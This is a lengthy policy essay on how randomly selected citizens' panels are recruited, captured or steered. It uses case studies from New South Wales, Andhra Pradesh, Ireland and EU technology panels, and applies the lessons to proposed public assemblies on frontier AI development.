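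In the *Independent Review of Container Deposit Legislation in New South Wales* (White, 2001), the team wrote to 2,000 households selected at random from a telephone directory, without revealing the topic. The 143 volunteers were therefore attracted by the process rather than by an interest in container deposits, and neither side could urge its supporters to accept. The team drew 16 people to fit quotas, without asking their opinions. It then told them the topic and asked whether they had any significant involvement in it, or worked or volunteered for an organisation concerned with it.

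The interest groups had their own reference group, which met four times and agreed on the jury's background document and programme. Hendriks (2002), in *Institutions of Deliberative Democratic Processes and Interest Groups*, recounts that the business groups still called the process biased and attacked the competence of the organisers and their advisers. They also called it pointless, arguing that their market surveys already measured public opinion. A 1997 survey by the beverage industry's environment council had found 77% support for refundable levies on cans and bottles. The groups lobbied the premier and the environment minister, who stood by the review. The groups withdrew a week before the jury was due to meet.

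Groups on both sides had asked why people with no knowledge of the issue should be involved, and most saw themselves as the only legitimate stakeholders. That objection applies to any randomly selected panel, and no record of how its members were selected could have answered it. White gives a more specific trigger for the walkout, a question about refillable containers in a separate opinion survey. The team dropped the question, but the groups did not respond to an invitation to appear before the jury. Both accounts come from people who ran the review (Hendriks managed its social research), and the companies might describe the events differently.

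The organisers could not let only one side speak, so they cancelled the other interest groups' presentations too. Officials and an academic gave the talks instead, and White answered questions for both sides. The organisers also renamed the jury a "citizens' forum". All 11 remaining members backed deposits, with conditions. Hendriks adds that many members were business people themselves and that they took the companies' concerns into account.

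New South Wales did not introduce deposits until 2017, according to *Container deposit schemes in Australia*, and the beverage industry strongly opposed them before then too. We can't tell how much the walkout contributed to the delay. The walkout may also have been a misjudgement, because support for deposits in the opinion survey fell from 71% to 59% after people read balanced information, which suggests that informed citizens found some of the industry's arguments persuasive.

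### The farmers' jury in Andhra Pradesh

In 2001, 19 people in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh spent six days judging Vision 2020, a government plan that would mechanise farming and cut the share of people living off the land from 70% to 40%. The jury was called Prajateerpu, or "people's verdict". Pimbert and Wakeford (2002) explain in *Prajateerpu* that the organisers rejected the electoral roll because it left out many poor people and did not exist in parts of one district. Researchers from the University of Hyderabad instead asked community groups and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) for names, then visited and interviewed the farmers. They wanted poor farmers who were open-minded, articulate and not closely connected to NGOs or political parties.

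The Andhra Pradesh Coalition in Defence of Diversity, a group of NGOs that work on sustainable farming, supplied some of the names and was one of the jury's organisers. The jury rejected much of the plan, including genetically modified crops.

The agrochemical company Syngenta had an obvious interest in that verdict, but its representative testified and afterwards praised the experience. The complaint came from the British aid ministry, DFID, which helped to fund Vision 2020 and had declined to take part in the jury. *Prajateerpu, power and knowledge* (Wakeford and Pimbert, 2004) reports that the head of DFID's India office accused the two researchers of misrepresenting its programmes in their report and complained to their employers, the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) and the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED). In a published reply, Graham-Harrison's *Reflections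 on the e-forum and Prajateerpu report*, DFID defended its approach to rural poverty and denied that it wholly endorsed highly industrialised farming.

IDS removed the jury's report from its bookshop, and the directors of both institutes put a disclaimer on the electronic copies. IIED dropped the disclaimer six months later, but IDS kept it. IDS, which conceded more, got 60% to 70% of its budget from DFID, while IIED got about 18%. Two institutes are too few to prove that funding made the difference, and this account comes from one side of the dispute. Still, a convener should expect a large funder to have influence over a panel's host, even if the funder takes no part in selecting the panel.

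The argument over the jurors took place mostly in an online forum that the institutes opened that summer. *Contributions on issues of representation in citizen juries and similar participatory approaches* (Stirling, Gaventa and colleagues, 2003) sets out the positions. Francisco Sagasti, a Peruvian policy researcher, thought that the groups that supplied the names almost certainly opposed modern farming. He added that the criteria conflicted, because articulate farmers have usually dealt with NGOs or parties. The two institutes' directors accepted that researchers may seek out opponents of a policy, but objected that the report had not acknowledged the resulting bias. John Gaventa of IDS replied that selective sampling is legitimate if it is transparent, and asked whether anybody would have complained about rigour if the jurors had endorsed the plan.

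Gaventa may have been right about the critics' motives, but that does not answer their criticism. The report stated that the selection favoured poor farmers, and it named the organisations that had helped, but its account of the selection does not discuss whether those organisations already opposed Vision 2020, which is what a reader most needed to know. As a modest remedy, the forum's moderators suggest in Scoones and Thompson (2003), *Participatory processes for policy change*, calling the group a "panel" instead of a "jury" to avoid the association with trials and verdicts.

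If an AI company filled a panel with names from its business customers, or a trade union filled one with names from its branches, the panel could be a good way to hear from those people, but it would not be evidence of what the public thinks.

### Which people are too close to the subject?

The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 excluded anyone who was, had been or intended to be an advocate for a group campaigning on one of its topics. It explained that interest groups could already make submissions. The recruiter asked about advocacy at the first interview and again in the checking call. People who had only expressed a view could stay, because a random selection will include some of them, but the chair asked members not to comment publicly on a topic while they were considering it.

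This is a sensible limit, since a panel of people without opinions would hardly resemble the public. But the rule would work badly for AI. An engineer at an AI company who had never lobbied for anything could truthfully answer no and be admitted, while someone who once volunteered for a campaign against facial recognition might have to leave. The question in New South Wales was better in this respect because it covered both paid staff and volunteers at any organisation concerned with the issue.

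Ireland's next assembly, on gender equality, excluded more groups. The Citizens' Assembly's *Members* page lists some categories of politicians and party members, people who work in the media, and campaigners on gender equality. When the organisers later needed replacements, they also excluded politicians' families and people in market research.

Companies could fairly complain if a panel barred their employees but admitted staff from campaign groups that want to restrict the companies. Public-interest advocates could reply that an employee's salary may depend on the outcome, which is rarely true of someone who just dislikes AI. A rule that bars paid staff and active spokespeople on both sides would answer the complaint and exclude very few people. If one adult in 2,000 worked for an AI developer, a random panel of 100 would include such a person about 5% of the time.

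Barring all shareholders in AI companies would exclude a large part of the middle class, because anyone whose pension is in a broad share fund probably owns a small stake in several of them. The organiser could ignore diversified funds and exclude only people with direct holdings above a published amount.

The definition of a campaigner offers more scope for capture. Suppose 1,000 volunteers are evenly split over strict AI rules, and supporters of strict rules are more likely to have been politically active:

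| Who is excluded | Supporters removed | Opponents removed | Supporters' share of the remaining pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Members of campaign groups | 50 | 10 | 48% |
| Anyone who has signed a petition on AI | 200 | 50 | 40% |

A ban on petition signers would reduce the supporters' share by ten percentage points, even though it sounds neutral. A company that wanted a friendlier panel would therefore ask for a broad definition of "campaigner" and a narrow definition of "employee". The organiser should publish who asked for each exclusion and how many volunteers it removed.

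Exclusions also let opponents attack a panel for failing to enforce them. The recruiter can check whether someone works for a company or appears on a lobbying register, but not whether they intend to become an advocate. The Pro Life Campaign's claim that an abortion-rights activist had got into the Irish assembly was damaging partly because the assembly had promised to keep such people out.

### Users, workers and attitudes to AI

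Companies could reasonably object to inviting residents in general, because someone who has never used a chatbot loses nothing if the panel recommends restricting it, yet would have as much say as someone who relies on it for work. But AI also affects people who don't use it, such as Snohomish County's emergency callers. And if 70% of adults use AI, a representative panel of 100 residents will still include about 70 users.

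Unions might argue for extra seats for workers whose jobs are at risk, much as Belgium gave extra seats to the young. A company could fairly object that this gives more votes to people with a stake in one outcome. Affected workers know things other people don't, but they can tell the panel about them as witnesses. If a convener wants more of them as members, it should announce the extra seats.

Companies may also want a quota on attitudes to AI, because they fear that worried people will be more likely to volunteer. This is a fair request, and critics of AI could make it too, since nobody knows in advance which side will volunteer more. But the quota would have to match the public's attitudes, which are hard to establish. The American polls mentioned at the start differed by up to 22 percentage points on whether AI was moving too fast, so the choice of poll could shift up to 22 seats on a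 panel of 100 from one side to the other.

A quota on how often people use AI would be less open to dispute than one on attitudes, like the German quota on diet, though volunteers could lie about their AI use or their diet. If the organiser sets a quota on attitudes, it should choose the question and the poll before anyone volunteers, and preferably get a company and a critic to agree on both.

### Who pays the recruiter?

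A recruiter handles the addresses, refusals and replacements, so AI companies and the public both have reason to care who hired it. A company could reasonably distrust a recruiter working for a minister who has already promised tough rules. It could also ask about the views of charitable foundations that fund a panel, as five did for the assembly in Snohomish County. The public has at least as much reason to distrust a recruiter paid by an AI company, especially if the recruiter hopes to win market research work from that company next year.

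Companies are already helping to run consultations. Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal are taking part in a public forum on AI agents, according to *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab convened the companies, and the Collective Intelligence Project advises them. A university's name alone can't show that a consultation is run honestly, though it may well be. Outsiders would need to see the contract, including whether it lets the sponsors change the sampling frame, see the pool before the draw or stop publication.

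Polling companies add a further complication because they keep lists of people who have agreed to take part in research. The Citizens' Assembly used such a list in 2020, when Covid-19 restrictions ruled out home visits and its substitutes did not fit some of the vacancies. Its recruiter, Amárach, telephoned members of its own research panel of nearly 5,000 adults, many but not all of whom it had originally found at random. That was reasonable in a pandemic, but for a disputed AI panel the recruiter would be choosing from a list that only it could see and that it might also use when working for technology companies.

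A public tender would help, as would a published list of the recruiter's technology and campaign clients over the past few years. If a company has to pay, it could pay into a fund controlled by an independent body, so the recruiter answers to that body.

### Urging people to accept

Random invitations protect a panel against a small lobby, but much less against an organisation that can reach a large part of the public. Suppose an organiser sends 20,000 letters and 4% of recipients would normally volunteer. An AI company could show all its users a message encouraging anyone who gets a letter about the AI panel to accept, or a campaign group could press its members to do so.

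| | Share of letters that reach the group | Share of its recipients who volunteer | Group's share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's keen users, no message | 30% | 4% | 30% |
| Company's keen users, after the message | 30% | 8% | 46% |
| Campaign group's members, no appeal | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| Campaign group's members, after the appeal | 5% | 20% | 21% |

These response rates are invented, but the example shows why this tactic is hard to catch. Every volunteer has a genuine invitation, and an auditor who repeated both random draws would find nothing wrong.

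Banning encouragement would also be wrong. Organisers themselves want more people to accept their invitations. Democracy Technologies reports that the German organisation Es geht LOS visits people who did not answer the first letter and often persuades them to take part. A company could fairly complain if unions and churches were allowed to encourage their members but it was not. Public-interest advocates could reply that few unions or churches can put a message on millions of screens at no cost, or change which users see it.

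The same rule could apply to everybody, banning payments for accepting an invitation and requiring public disclosure of any organised appeal. Organisers could ask volunteers on the registration form whether an organisation had encouraged them to accept. They could also survey a random sample of the people who ignored the invitation, as EPFL partly managed to do, to see whether one camp had volunteered at an unusual rate. Hiding the topic, as in New South Wales, would prevent most mobilisation, but is hardly possible for a panel that has been in the news.

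### Objecting before the draw

Courts have long had procedures for disputes over who sits on a jury. In American federal courts, a party can challenge the whole jury list if officials broke the selection rules, and can inspect the selection records to prepare the challenge. It must bring the challenge before the questioning of potential jurors begins or within seven days of when it could have discovered the fault, whichever is earlier. Luis Colon Osorio brought this general type of challenge in Connecticut. Parties can also ask the judge to remove an individual for a stated reason, such as working for one of the companies in the case. Each side can reject a limited number of jurors without giving a reason, though the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that prosecutors may not reject jurors because of their race.

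Challenges to the whole list would suit citizens' panels, but a right to reject individual members without giving a reason would not. Suppose a panel of 40 is evenly split, and a company may reject six members. If it removes six supporters of strict rules and their replacements are evenly split, the panel will have 17 supporters and 23 opponents. Giving campaigners six rejections as well would restore the balance, but the panel would lose the people with the strongest views on both sides.

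Companies should not get the volunteers' names, since people might then be afraid to serve. A company could still raise conflicts of interest by giving the independent examiner a list of its staff, and a campaign group could do the same. The examiner would privately compare the lists with the pool and remove anyone the published rules exclude.

A panel would need two objection periods. The first would come before the invitations go out, because a fault in the sampling frame is expensive to correct once 20,000 letters are in the post. During this period, anyone could object to the frame, quotas, exclusions or choice of recruiter. The second would come after registration closes, when the organiser would publish totals for the pool and people could object to wrongful rejections or suspicious numbers. Two weeks each would probably be enough. The examiner would publish a reasoned answer to every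 objection and then finalise the pool before the organiser obtained the random seed.

The IETF's deadline for complaints about its list of volunteers works similarly. After the Andhra Pradesh jury, Biksham Gujja of the conservation organisation WWF wrote in his contribution to Stirling and colleagues that people with power will question a jury's representativeness whenever they dislike its verdict. He said they should raise the issue before the deliberation. But a deadline has to allow for faults that nobody could have found in time, such as the Irish recruiter's use of friends and family.

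Companies might use objections to delay the process, so an objection should stop it only if the examiner finds a serious fault. Objectors should also have to disclose who is paying them. The objection periods would also help prevent industry capture, because campaigners could challenge a rule that a company had proposed, provided the organiser had published who proposed it.

None of this would force a company to accept the result. The business groups in New South Wales agreed to the jury's programme and walked out anyway. But a company that attacked an AI panel's membership after losing would have to explain why it had not objected while the organiser could still change the rules.

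## What can still bias a panel after an honest draw?

After an honest draw, a company or the convener can still try to influence what the panel members hear. Somebody has to write the question, prepare the briefing material, choose the speakers, run the discussions, set the voting rule and decide what to do with the recommendations. In *Debating Sortition*, Hennig, Lafont and colleagues (2023) disagree about how much power panels should have. But even Brett Hennig, who co-founded the Sortition Foundation and recruits panels for a living, thinks that what happens in the meetings matters at least as much as the lottery.

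### Two European panels on technology

*Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) studied how organisers handled these choices in two panels. In 2023 the European Commission brought together 150 people from across the EU to discuss virtual worlds, the simulated environments some companies were promoting as the metaverse. In 2024 the Belgian presidency held its 60-member panel on AI. The consultancy Missions Publiques helped run both panels, and had lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology before the Commission chose the topic.

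Both researchers attended all three sessions of each panel. They took notes in the plenary meetings and in as many small groups as they could, interviewed organisers, and talked to facilitators and members. They also sorted the recommendations by theme and listed the speakers by employer. In Belgium they could follow only the French-speaking groups.

The Commission asked its panel what should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds". Members could discuss what kind of virtual worlds they wanted, but the question assumed that Europe should develop them. The briefing document listed trying on clothes while shopping online as the first benefit. Members then made magazine collages of good and bad virtual worlds in 2050, before they had learned much about the technology, and those visions became the basis for the recommendations. An improv comedy troupe joined the experts in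 answering members' questions, and one member was still asking what the metaverse was in the last working session.

Commission staff supplied more of the expert input than any other group, followed by academics and then by companies and IT consultants. A Renault manager spoke, and the organisers showed a three-minute promotional film about the carmaker's "industrial metaverse" without offering a critical view of it. More than a quarter of the panel's 23 recommendations concerned research, innovation and the labour market. Only one mentioned penalties for companies, and only one mentioned binding legislation.

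The Belgian organisers took a looser approach and gave members no briefing at the start. Members began with their own impressions of AI, then saw demonstrations of 15 applications. The suggested books and films included works by Microsoft's president and the head of its AI division, as well as the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business. Petit and Oleart noticed that trade unions were absent, as were digital rights campaigners, some of whom were arguing at the time that the EU's new AI Act was too weak.

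They also describe a moderator cutting off a member who had pointed out that speakers on defence kept mentioning the war in Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI in Gaza. The expert later acknowledged the point briefly.

Petit and Oleart's most serious evidence concerns the speakers at the final session. The organisers thought that members had been too critical of AI in the early sessions, and told the researchers that they had changed the line-up to "re-balance" this. But the researchers found that no expert had directly attacked AI, so the organisers were correcting the members' opinions. Adding a speaker would have been reasonable if members had heard only one side.

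### Did the organisers steer the members, or did the members agree?

Petit and Oleart call the panels "citizenwashing". They take the term from earlier work, where it means creating the illusion of acting for a representative group of people without seriously considering what those people want. They make a slightly different charge, arguing that the organisers shaped what the members wanted, so that the results supported policies on which large technology companies had already lobbied heavily.

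Their main evidence about outcomes is that the recommendations largely matched EU policy. But the members might have agreed with that policy without being steered. Suppose a steered panel would endorse existing policy 90% of the time and an unsteered one 60% of the time. Someone who initially put the chance of steering at 50% should raise it only to 60% after seeing the panel endorse the policy. If an unsteered panel would endorse the policy just 10% of the time, they should raise it to 90%. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on what the public would have thought after balanced hearings, which nobody measured.

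Scholars have had the same argument about Ireland. The political scientist Christopher Achen thought the Irish assembly on abortion had largely served to take the blame for a change that politicians and the public already wanted. In a symposium introduced by Mansbridge, Landemore replies that a random sample ought to agree with the public. Her reply is convincing because the referendum provided a separate measure of public opinion, which was missing for virtual worlds.

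One test for bias is whether a panel ever contradicted its convener. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) reports that the Belgian members did so several times. Only months after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, members were surprised that it treated deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) as low-risk, and wanted them reclassified as high-risk. They called AI monopolies unsustainable and potentially a danger to democracy. They also proposed financial penalties for uses of AI that failed environmental and social criteria, and suggested exploring a universal basic income.

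Petit and Oleart's summary of this document is too harsh. They say that private investment, low taxes and partnerships with business dominate its economic proposals, with little attention to social or environmental effects. The members did ask for more investment and looser rules on public funding for European AI companies, but one of their nine main messages was about the environment and another was about keeping humans in control. They also wanted several European rivals to American firms, so their proposals are much closer to EU industrial policy than to what Google or Microsoft would ask for. Petit and Oleart are more convincing when they call the proposals vague and point out that the panel ignored the poorly paid workers whose labour AI depends on.

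The Swiss panel is a rough comparison. The 20 proposals in the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* also combine regulation of AI with support for its use. Perhaps many people simply want both. But an AI research centre convened that panel, so it is not a neutral benchmark either.

The Belgian organisers gave members the same questionnaire at the start and the end. These are some of the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5:

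| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Trust in the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| People chosen by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The organisers treat these changes as a sign that panels transform their members. The same changes would also be expected if the demonstrations and the new speakers had persuaded members to favour AI. People may have good reasons to worry less once they understand a technology, and without a comparison group there is no way to separate learning from persuasion. Oddly, the members' average rating of the threat to employment fell close to the minimum, although their written text warns of unemployment, lost pay and threatened professions.

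Participant observation is a good way to establish what happened. Petit and Oleart can report a moderator's interruption, a promotional film that went unchallenged, and the organisers' stated reason for changing the speakers. An official report would probably have omitted all three. But observers cannot know what the members would have recommended with other speakers, and readers cannot tell how many critical comments passed without interruption. With complete recordings, independent coders could count the interruptions and check whether critics of AI were interrupted more often.

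The Belgian organisers did record several discussions, to test whether software could transcribe them and OpenAI's GPT-4 could summarise them. Petit and Oleart call the transcription test unsuccessful, whereas the organisers report excellent results with professional microphones and failures with some laptop recordings. The summaries mostly agreed with the facilitators' notes, though a few left out details. Organisers of a panel about AI companies would be wise to have people write the official summaries, or at least to avoid software from a company with a stake in the result.

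### How the voting rule can decide the result

The Belgian members approved all nine messages almost unanimously, but the organisers asked them whether they agreed to "put this message in the report", which is easier to accept than the message itself. One member abstained on a message he agreed with because he felt he had little chance to take part in the debate.

Many handbooks recommend that a proposal need support from about 80% of members. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, explain why this appeals to people who worry about small panels. If 80% of members support a proposal, the panel could overstate public support by almost 30 percentage points and most of the public would still be in favour.

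Requiring 80% support strongly biases a panel towards leaving things as they are. Suppose 70% of the public would support a new rule after hearing the evidence, and a random panel of 40 votes on it, with each member deciding independently. The rule has a more than 99% chance of winning a simple majority but only about an 11% chance of reaching 80%.

The wording of the proposal can then affect the result. If 60% of a panel want AI developers to need a licence and 40% do not, a proposal to introduce licences fails under the 80% rule. If licences already exist, a proposal to abolish them fails too. Whoever benefits from the current law can therefore win with the support of only a minority of the panel. A convener could reduce this bias by publishing the exact vote on every proposal, including those that fail, and letting readers judge how much support is enough.

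A high threshold also cannot make up for arguments the members never heard. Spada and Peixoto imagine a panel that overwhelmingly prefers option A because the people who would have persuaded it to choose B are missing. A missing speaker can have the same effect, and the near-unanimous result would look reassuring.

### Why should everyone else defer to the panel?

Even perfectly balanced hearings would not answer philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection. She opposes giving panels the power to decide because everyone else would have to defer to a few people they did not choose and cannot remove. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) calls deference "blind" when people have no reason to expect the decision to match what they would have chosen, given their own values and the relevant information.

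A voter who knows nothing about AI is not deferring blindly in this sense if they follow a party whose values they share. A panel is different because its members hold opposing values, and an outsider has no more reason to identify with its majority than with its minority. Some defenders reply that people see panel members as like themselves, as the respondents in Northern Ireland did. Lafont answers that those respondents also wanted the opposing camp included, so they evidently did not expect every member to speak for them.

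The political theorist Robert Goodin suggested that someone might defer to majorities because, under certain conditions, majority rule gives each person their way as often as possible. Lafont accepts that this deference would not be blind, because the person expects the decisions to match their values. The same reasoning could justify deferring to a random panel, but only for people with grounds to think that most others would share their view after the hearings, and people with unusual values have no such grounds.

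Other defenders think that people who have no time to study an issue before a referendum could vote as the panel recommends. Lafont objects that this could turn 65% support into 80% and make the public look much more convinced than it is. She would rather use panels to start a public debate than to settle one. Laws on vaccination or climate change also need people to cooperate, and persuading a hundred panel members does not persuade the millions who were absent.

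Her objection is weaker against panels that only advise, like the two European ones, but those panels also did little to start a public debate. The Belgian organisers invited the press every weekend, but very few journalists came, and the members complained about this in their own text.

Spada and Peixoto dispute the claim that panels represent the public. Besides the familiar problems of incomplete address lists and low acceptance rates, they raise statistical ones, including small panel size. The median panel in the OECD's database has 40 members. If 60% of the public support a policy, support in random groups of 40 will typically range from 45% to 75% before anyone deliberates.

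Panel members also influence one another. One persuasive person or a bad-tempered group can change the result, so a single panel is like an experiment run only once. A larger panel does not fully solve this. To estimate what the whole public would conclude, organisers would need to run several independent panels and average their results. This is expensive, and the results are hard to average when each panel writes its own proposals.

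Landemore responds to a similar criticism from Achen by conceding that panels are imperfectly representative but pointing out that parliaments are far worse, since they overrepresent wealthy, urban, educated men. That is a good answer to anyone who prefers to let parliament decide because it resembles the public more closely. It is a weaker answer to Lafont, because voters can remove their representatives. Landemore partly meets that concern by supporting referendums, including citizen-initiated ones, and she thinks a legitimate system needs some moments of mass approval.

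Fishkin, who developed the deliberative poll, a type of mini-public, also wants more of the public to deliberate. He admits that his solution is elaborate and expensive, but argues that the only obstacle is a lack of political will.

Spada and Peixoto would keep panels but justify them more modestly, as a way to include people whom other processes have missed or to stop organised minorities from taking over. When the Obama White House let the public vote on questions for the president, seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget concerned legalising marijuana, after a campaign by a pro-legalisation group. A lottery would have made that much harder. Preventing such takeovers also seems the most defensible reason to use sortition on AI, since a panel of 40 people can be hard to pack even if it can't speak for a nation.

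### What an honest lottery can hide

In *Debating Sortition*, the political scientist Samuel Bagg warns that even a perfectly representative group can be corrupted later in the process. He suspects that powerful interests might find randomly chosen citizens easier to influence than politicians, because the citizens have no party or organisation to support them.

The Belgian questionnaire gives a sense of scale. Average trust in AI rose by 1.2 points during the panel. To raise the average that much by packing the panel, an organiser would have had to replace half of the 60 members with people who gave AI the maximum score:

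0.5 × 2.6 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.8

Replacing 30 panel members would be hard to hide, but inviting different speakers requires no fraud. If conveners make only the draw checkable, anyone who wants a particular result will therefore concentrate on the later stages, where they may already have had more influence.

The lottery could then make matters worse by leading people to trust the rest of the process too. A minister could truthfully announce that independent examiners had verified the selection, and a journalist might report that they had verified the panel. Critics who complained about the speakers would seem to be disputing a result that experts had confirmed. It is unclear how often this happens. Few Germans remembered the nutrition assembly's lottery, so the effect on the general public may be small. It could be larger among officials and reporters, who are more likely to read the organiser's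 description of the process.

An auditor can limit the damage by stating in the first line of the certificate that it covers only the selection. The organiser should also have to list the later stages that nobody has examined.

### Safeguards for the later stages

An oversight board can check the question, briefing material and speakers before the panel meets. The Belgian panel had a committee of experts on AI, deliberation and government, which met four times and could observe the sessions. But the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union also gave the committee the job of promoting the panel, which could make it harder for the committee to criticise the panel if needed.

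A board with members from opposing sides has more reason to look for bias. The opposing groups in New South Wales agreed on their jury's programme before the industry walked out, so such a board can work, but the agreement may not last. Letting each side add a speaker would be safer than letting it veto one, because a side that expects to lose could use vetoes to stop the hearings. The board should also be able to change the question, which would have allowed a panel on virtual worlds to consider whether public money should support them at all.

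Organisers should publish the list of speakers, with their employers, relevant funding and who proposed them, and explain every late change. Petit and Oleart used the panels' own materials to work out which sectors the speakers came from. This shows that disclosure helps outsiders find an imbalance, though not that it prevents one.

Independent evaluation has a better record. The German evaluators contradicted both the Bundestag's assurance about replacements and the AfD's charge of manipulation. An evaluation is worth paying for if it can find fault with the convener as well as its critics. Evaluators should have recordings of the small groups, where much of the steering would happen, and should survey members on whether they felt free to disagree.

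A stronger test would vary the speakers. Belgium had 1,170 volunteers for 60 seats, so it could easily have filled two panels. Each side could have chosen most of the speakers for one of them, with the same question and facilitators for both. If the panels had reached similar conclusions, the choice of speakers probably didn't explain the result. Different conclusions would have been a reason for caution, although two panels can also differ by chance. Adding a second panel would roughly double the cost of the meetings, which is hard to justify for a municipal panel but reasonable for a decision worth billions.

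The convener's response to the recommendations is the last opportunity for bias. The Commission published its strategy on virtual worlds three months after the panel ended and, according to Petit and Oleart, mostly cited recommendations that supported its own arguments. The Belgian panel's convener was even less obliged to act on its findings. One of the panel's organisers told Democracy Technologies that it would be "an amazing success" if anyone took the findings into consideration when setting the EU's agenda on AI.

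Landemore defends panels' influence with OECD figures showing that authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations in 81% of cases. Those figures cover only the 55 cases with data, out of more than 600, and authorities may be more willing to report their successes. Acceptance is also weak evidence of influence if the authority had already planned to do what the panel recommended. Her example of Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, is more persuasive. A citizens' council there shaped the regional parliament's agenda and debates for over a year.

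A duty to respond should therefore require the convener to publish its current plans before the panel first meets. The convener would then answer every recommendation in writing by a fixed date, explain each refusal, and note anything it had already planned to do. Readers could compare the two documents to see what, if anything, the panel had changed.

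## Would checkable selection work for a panel on frontier AI rules?

So far, public panels on AI have given advice that no large company or government had much reason to fight. Two proposals from 2026 would give citizens a say, on a global scale, in how fast companies develop the most capable models. Many of those who would want to discredit such a panel would have the money to search its selection process for faults.

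### Why a slowdown needs a witness

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in frontier AI and promised outside evaluators the same kind of access to the company's systems that employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and made the same promise. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that the race will go on regardless. Each company fears that the others will overtake it, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other. American companies and officials also use the rivalry with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

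Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Everyone would rather have the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will go after the hare.

Some invented payoffs show how this works for a country that must choose between pacing its AI development and racing:

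| | If the other country paces | If the other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from pacing | 4 | 0 |
| Payoff from racing | 3 | 2 |

If the country thinks the other will pace with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from pacing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Pacing is better when *p* is above two thirds. Evidence that raised the country's confidence from 50% to 80% would therefore change its choice without any threat of punishment. Confidence is harder to reach with more players. If a company has five rivals and each is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 0.9^5, or 59%, which is below the two-thirds threshold.

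So the players need assurance, which for Landemore and Tang means verification plus a witness whom all sides believe. The evaluators could verify, but the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company has little reason to be reassured, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang therefore want their citizens' assembly to be independent of companies and governments and to reflect humanity's diversity.

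Whether assurance helps depends on whether this really is a stag hunt. If the payoff from racing alone is 5 instead of 3, the country does better by racing even if it fully trusts its rival. Landemore and Tang think that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone. President Trump apparently disagrees. Hendrix reports that in September he rejected calls for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins".

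Randomly chosen citizens also can't tell from a tour of a data centre whether a company is training a forbidden model. But they could set the risk thresholds instead of the companies, choose the evaluators and question them in public. Their advantage would be having no stake in the answer, so a suspicious government would look hard at how they were selected. Most of the public never hears about a panel's selection, but an American or Chinese official deciding whether to believe this panel would have staff who could rerun the selection program. Each government could also contribute a sealed number to the program's random seed. Auditability may therefore matter more to governments than the surveys of public trust suggest.

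### Starting with the companies' own chatbots

A month before the essay with Tang, Landemore proposed a faster process that depends on the companies. In Fortune (2023), she, Tang and Andrew Sorota had already called for a global assembly on AI. She still prefers a global assembly, but thinks there may be too little time to start with one.

Her plan has three tiers. AI models would first ask users around the world what they want from AI and what it should never do, and draft a kind of constitution within months. People would then discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. She suggests that the United Nations convene it. No court could enforce the result, but she hopes it would gain influence over decades,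 as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

The two proposals are in tension. If evaluators hired by the companies cannot reassure a rival, a consultation run through the companies' own products can hardly reassure one either. The companies would control who saw the questions, which model was used to ask them and how it summarised the answers. A company that opposed licensing could skew the results by changing the follow-up questions, without falsifying any replies.

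Landemore acknowledges many of these problems. She says that users may be unrepresentative, and she cites The Economist's comparison of 25 AI models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models' answers were more secular or individualistic than those of any society. She also worries that if one model wrote the draft, outsiders would have no independent record to check it against. A dialogue between several models might leave a record of rejected positions, but a few companies would still control all the models.

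She argues in defence that the first democratic constitutions also excluded people, notably women, and that later generations corrected them. But American women waited more than 130 years for a constitutional right to vote, and she favours using the companies because she thinks there may be only a few years to act.

The proposals could work together if the consultation only gathered arguments for an independent assembly to consider. The companies would have to give the raw answers, with names removed, to several universities, which could publish competing summaries. The assembly would also need to be free to discard the draft, although whoever writes a first draft usually has a lot of influence over the final text.

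### How the Global Assembly found its members

A global assembly has no world population register to draw from. The Global Assembly of 2021 still brought together 100 people to discuss the climate crisis around the time of the COP26 summit. Its organisers ruled out censuses and electoral registers partly because these tend to miss refugees, nomads and homeless people, according to Participedia's *Global Assembly on the Climate & Ecological Crisis* (2022).

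According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, the organisers randomly selected 100 points on the map in June 2021, using NASA population data to make crowded areas more likely to be picked. They limited how many points populous countries could have. They published the data and code, and streamed a draw on Facebook.

The points fell in 49 countries, with 18 each in China and India and five in the United States. None fell in Japan, Taiwan or the Netherlands, which are important to making AI chips. An AI assembly chosen this way could easily leave them out too.

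Next, the organisers looked for a "community host" near each point, such as a library, sports club or religious group. Each host was supposed to find four to six candidates within 200 kilometres, an area almost the size of England. A second lottery then chose one person for each point from the overall pool of 675 candidates, balancing the assembly by age, gender, education and attitude to climate change.

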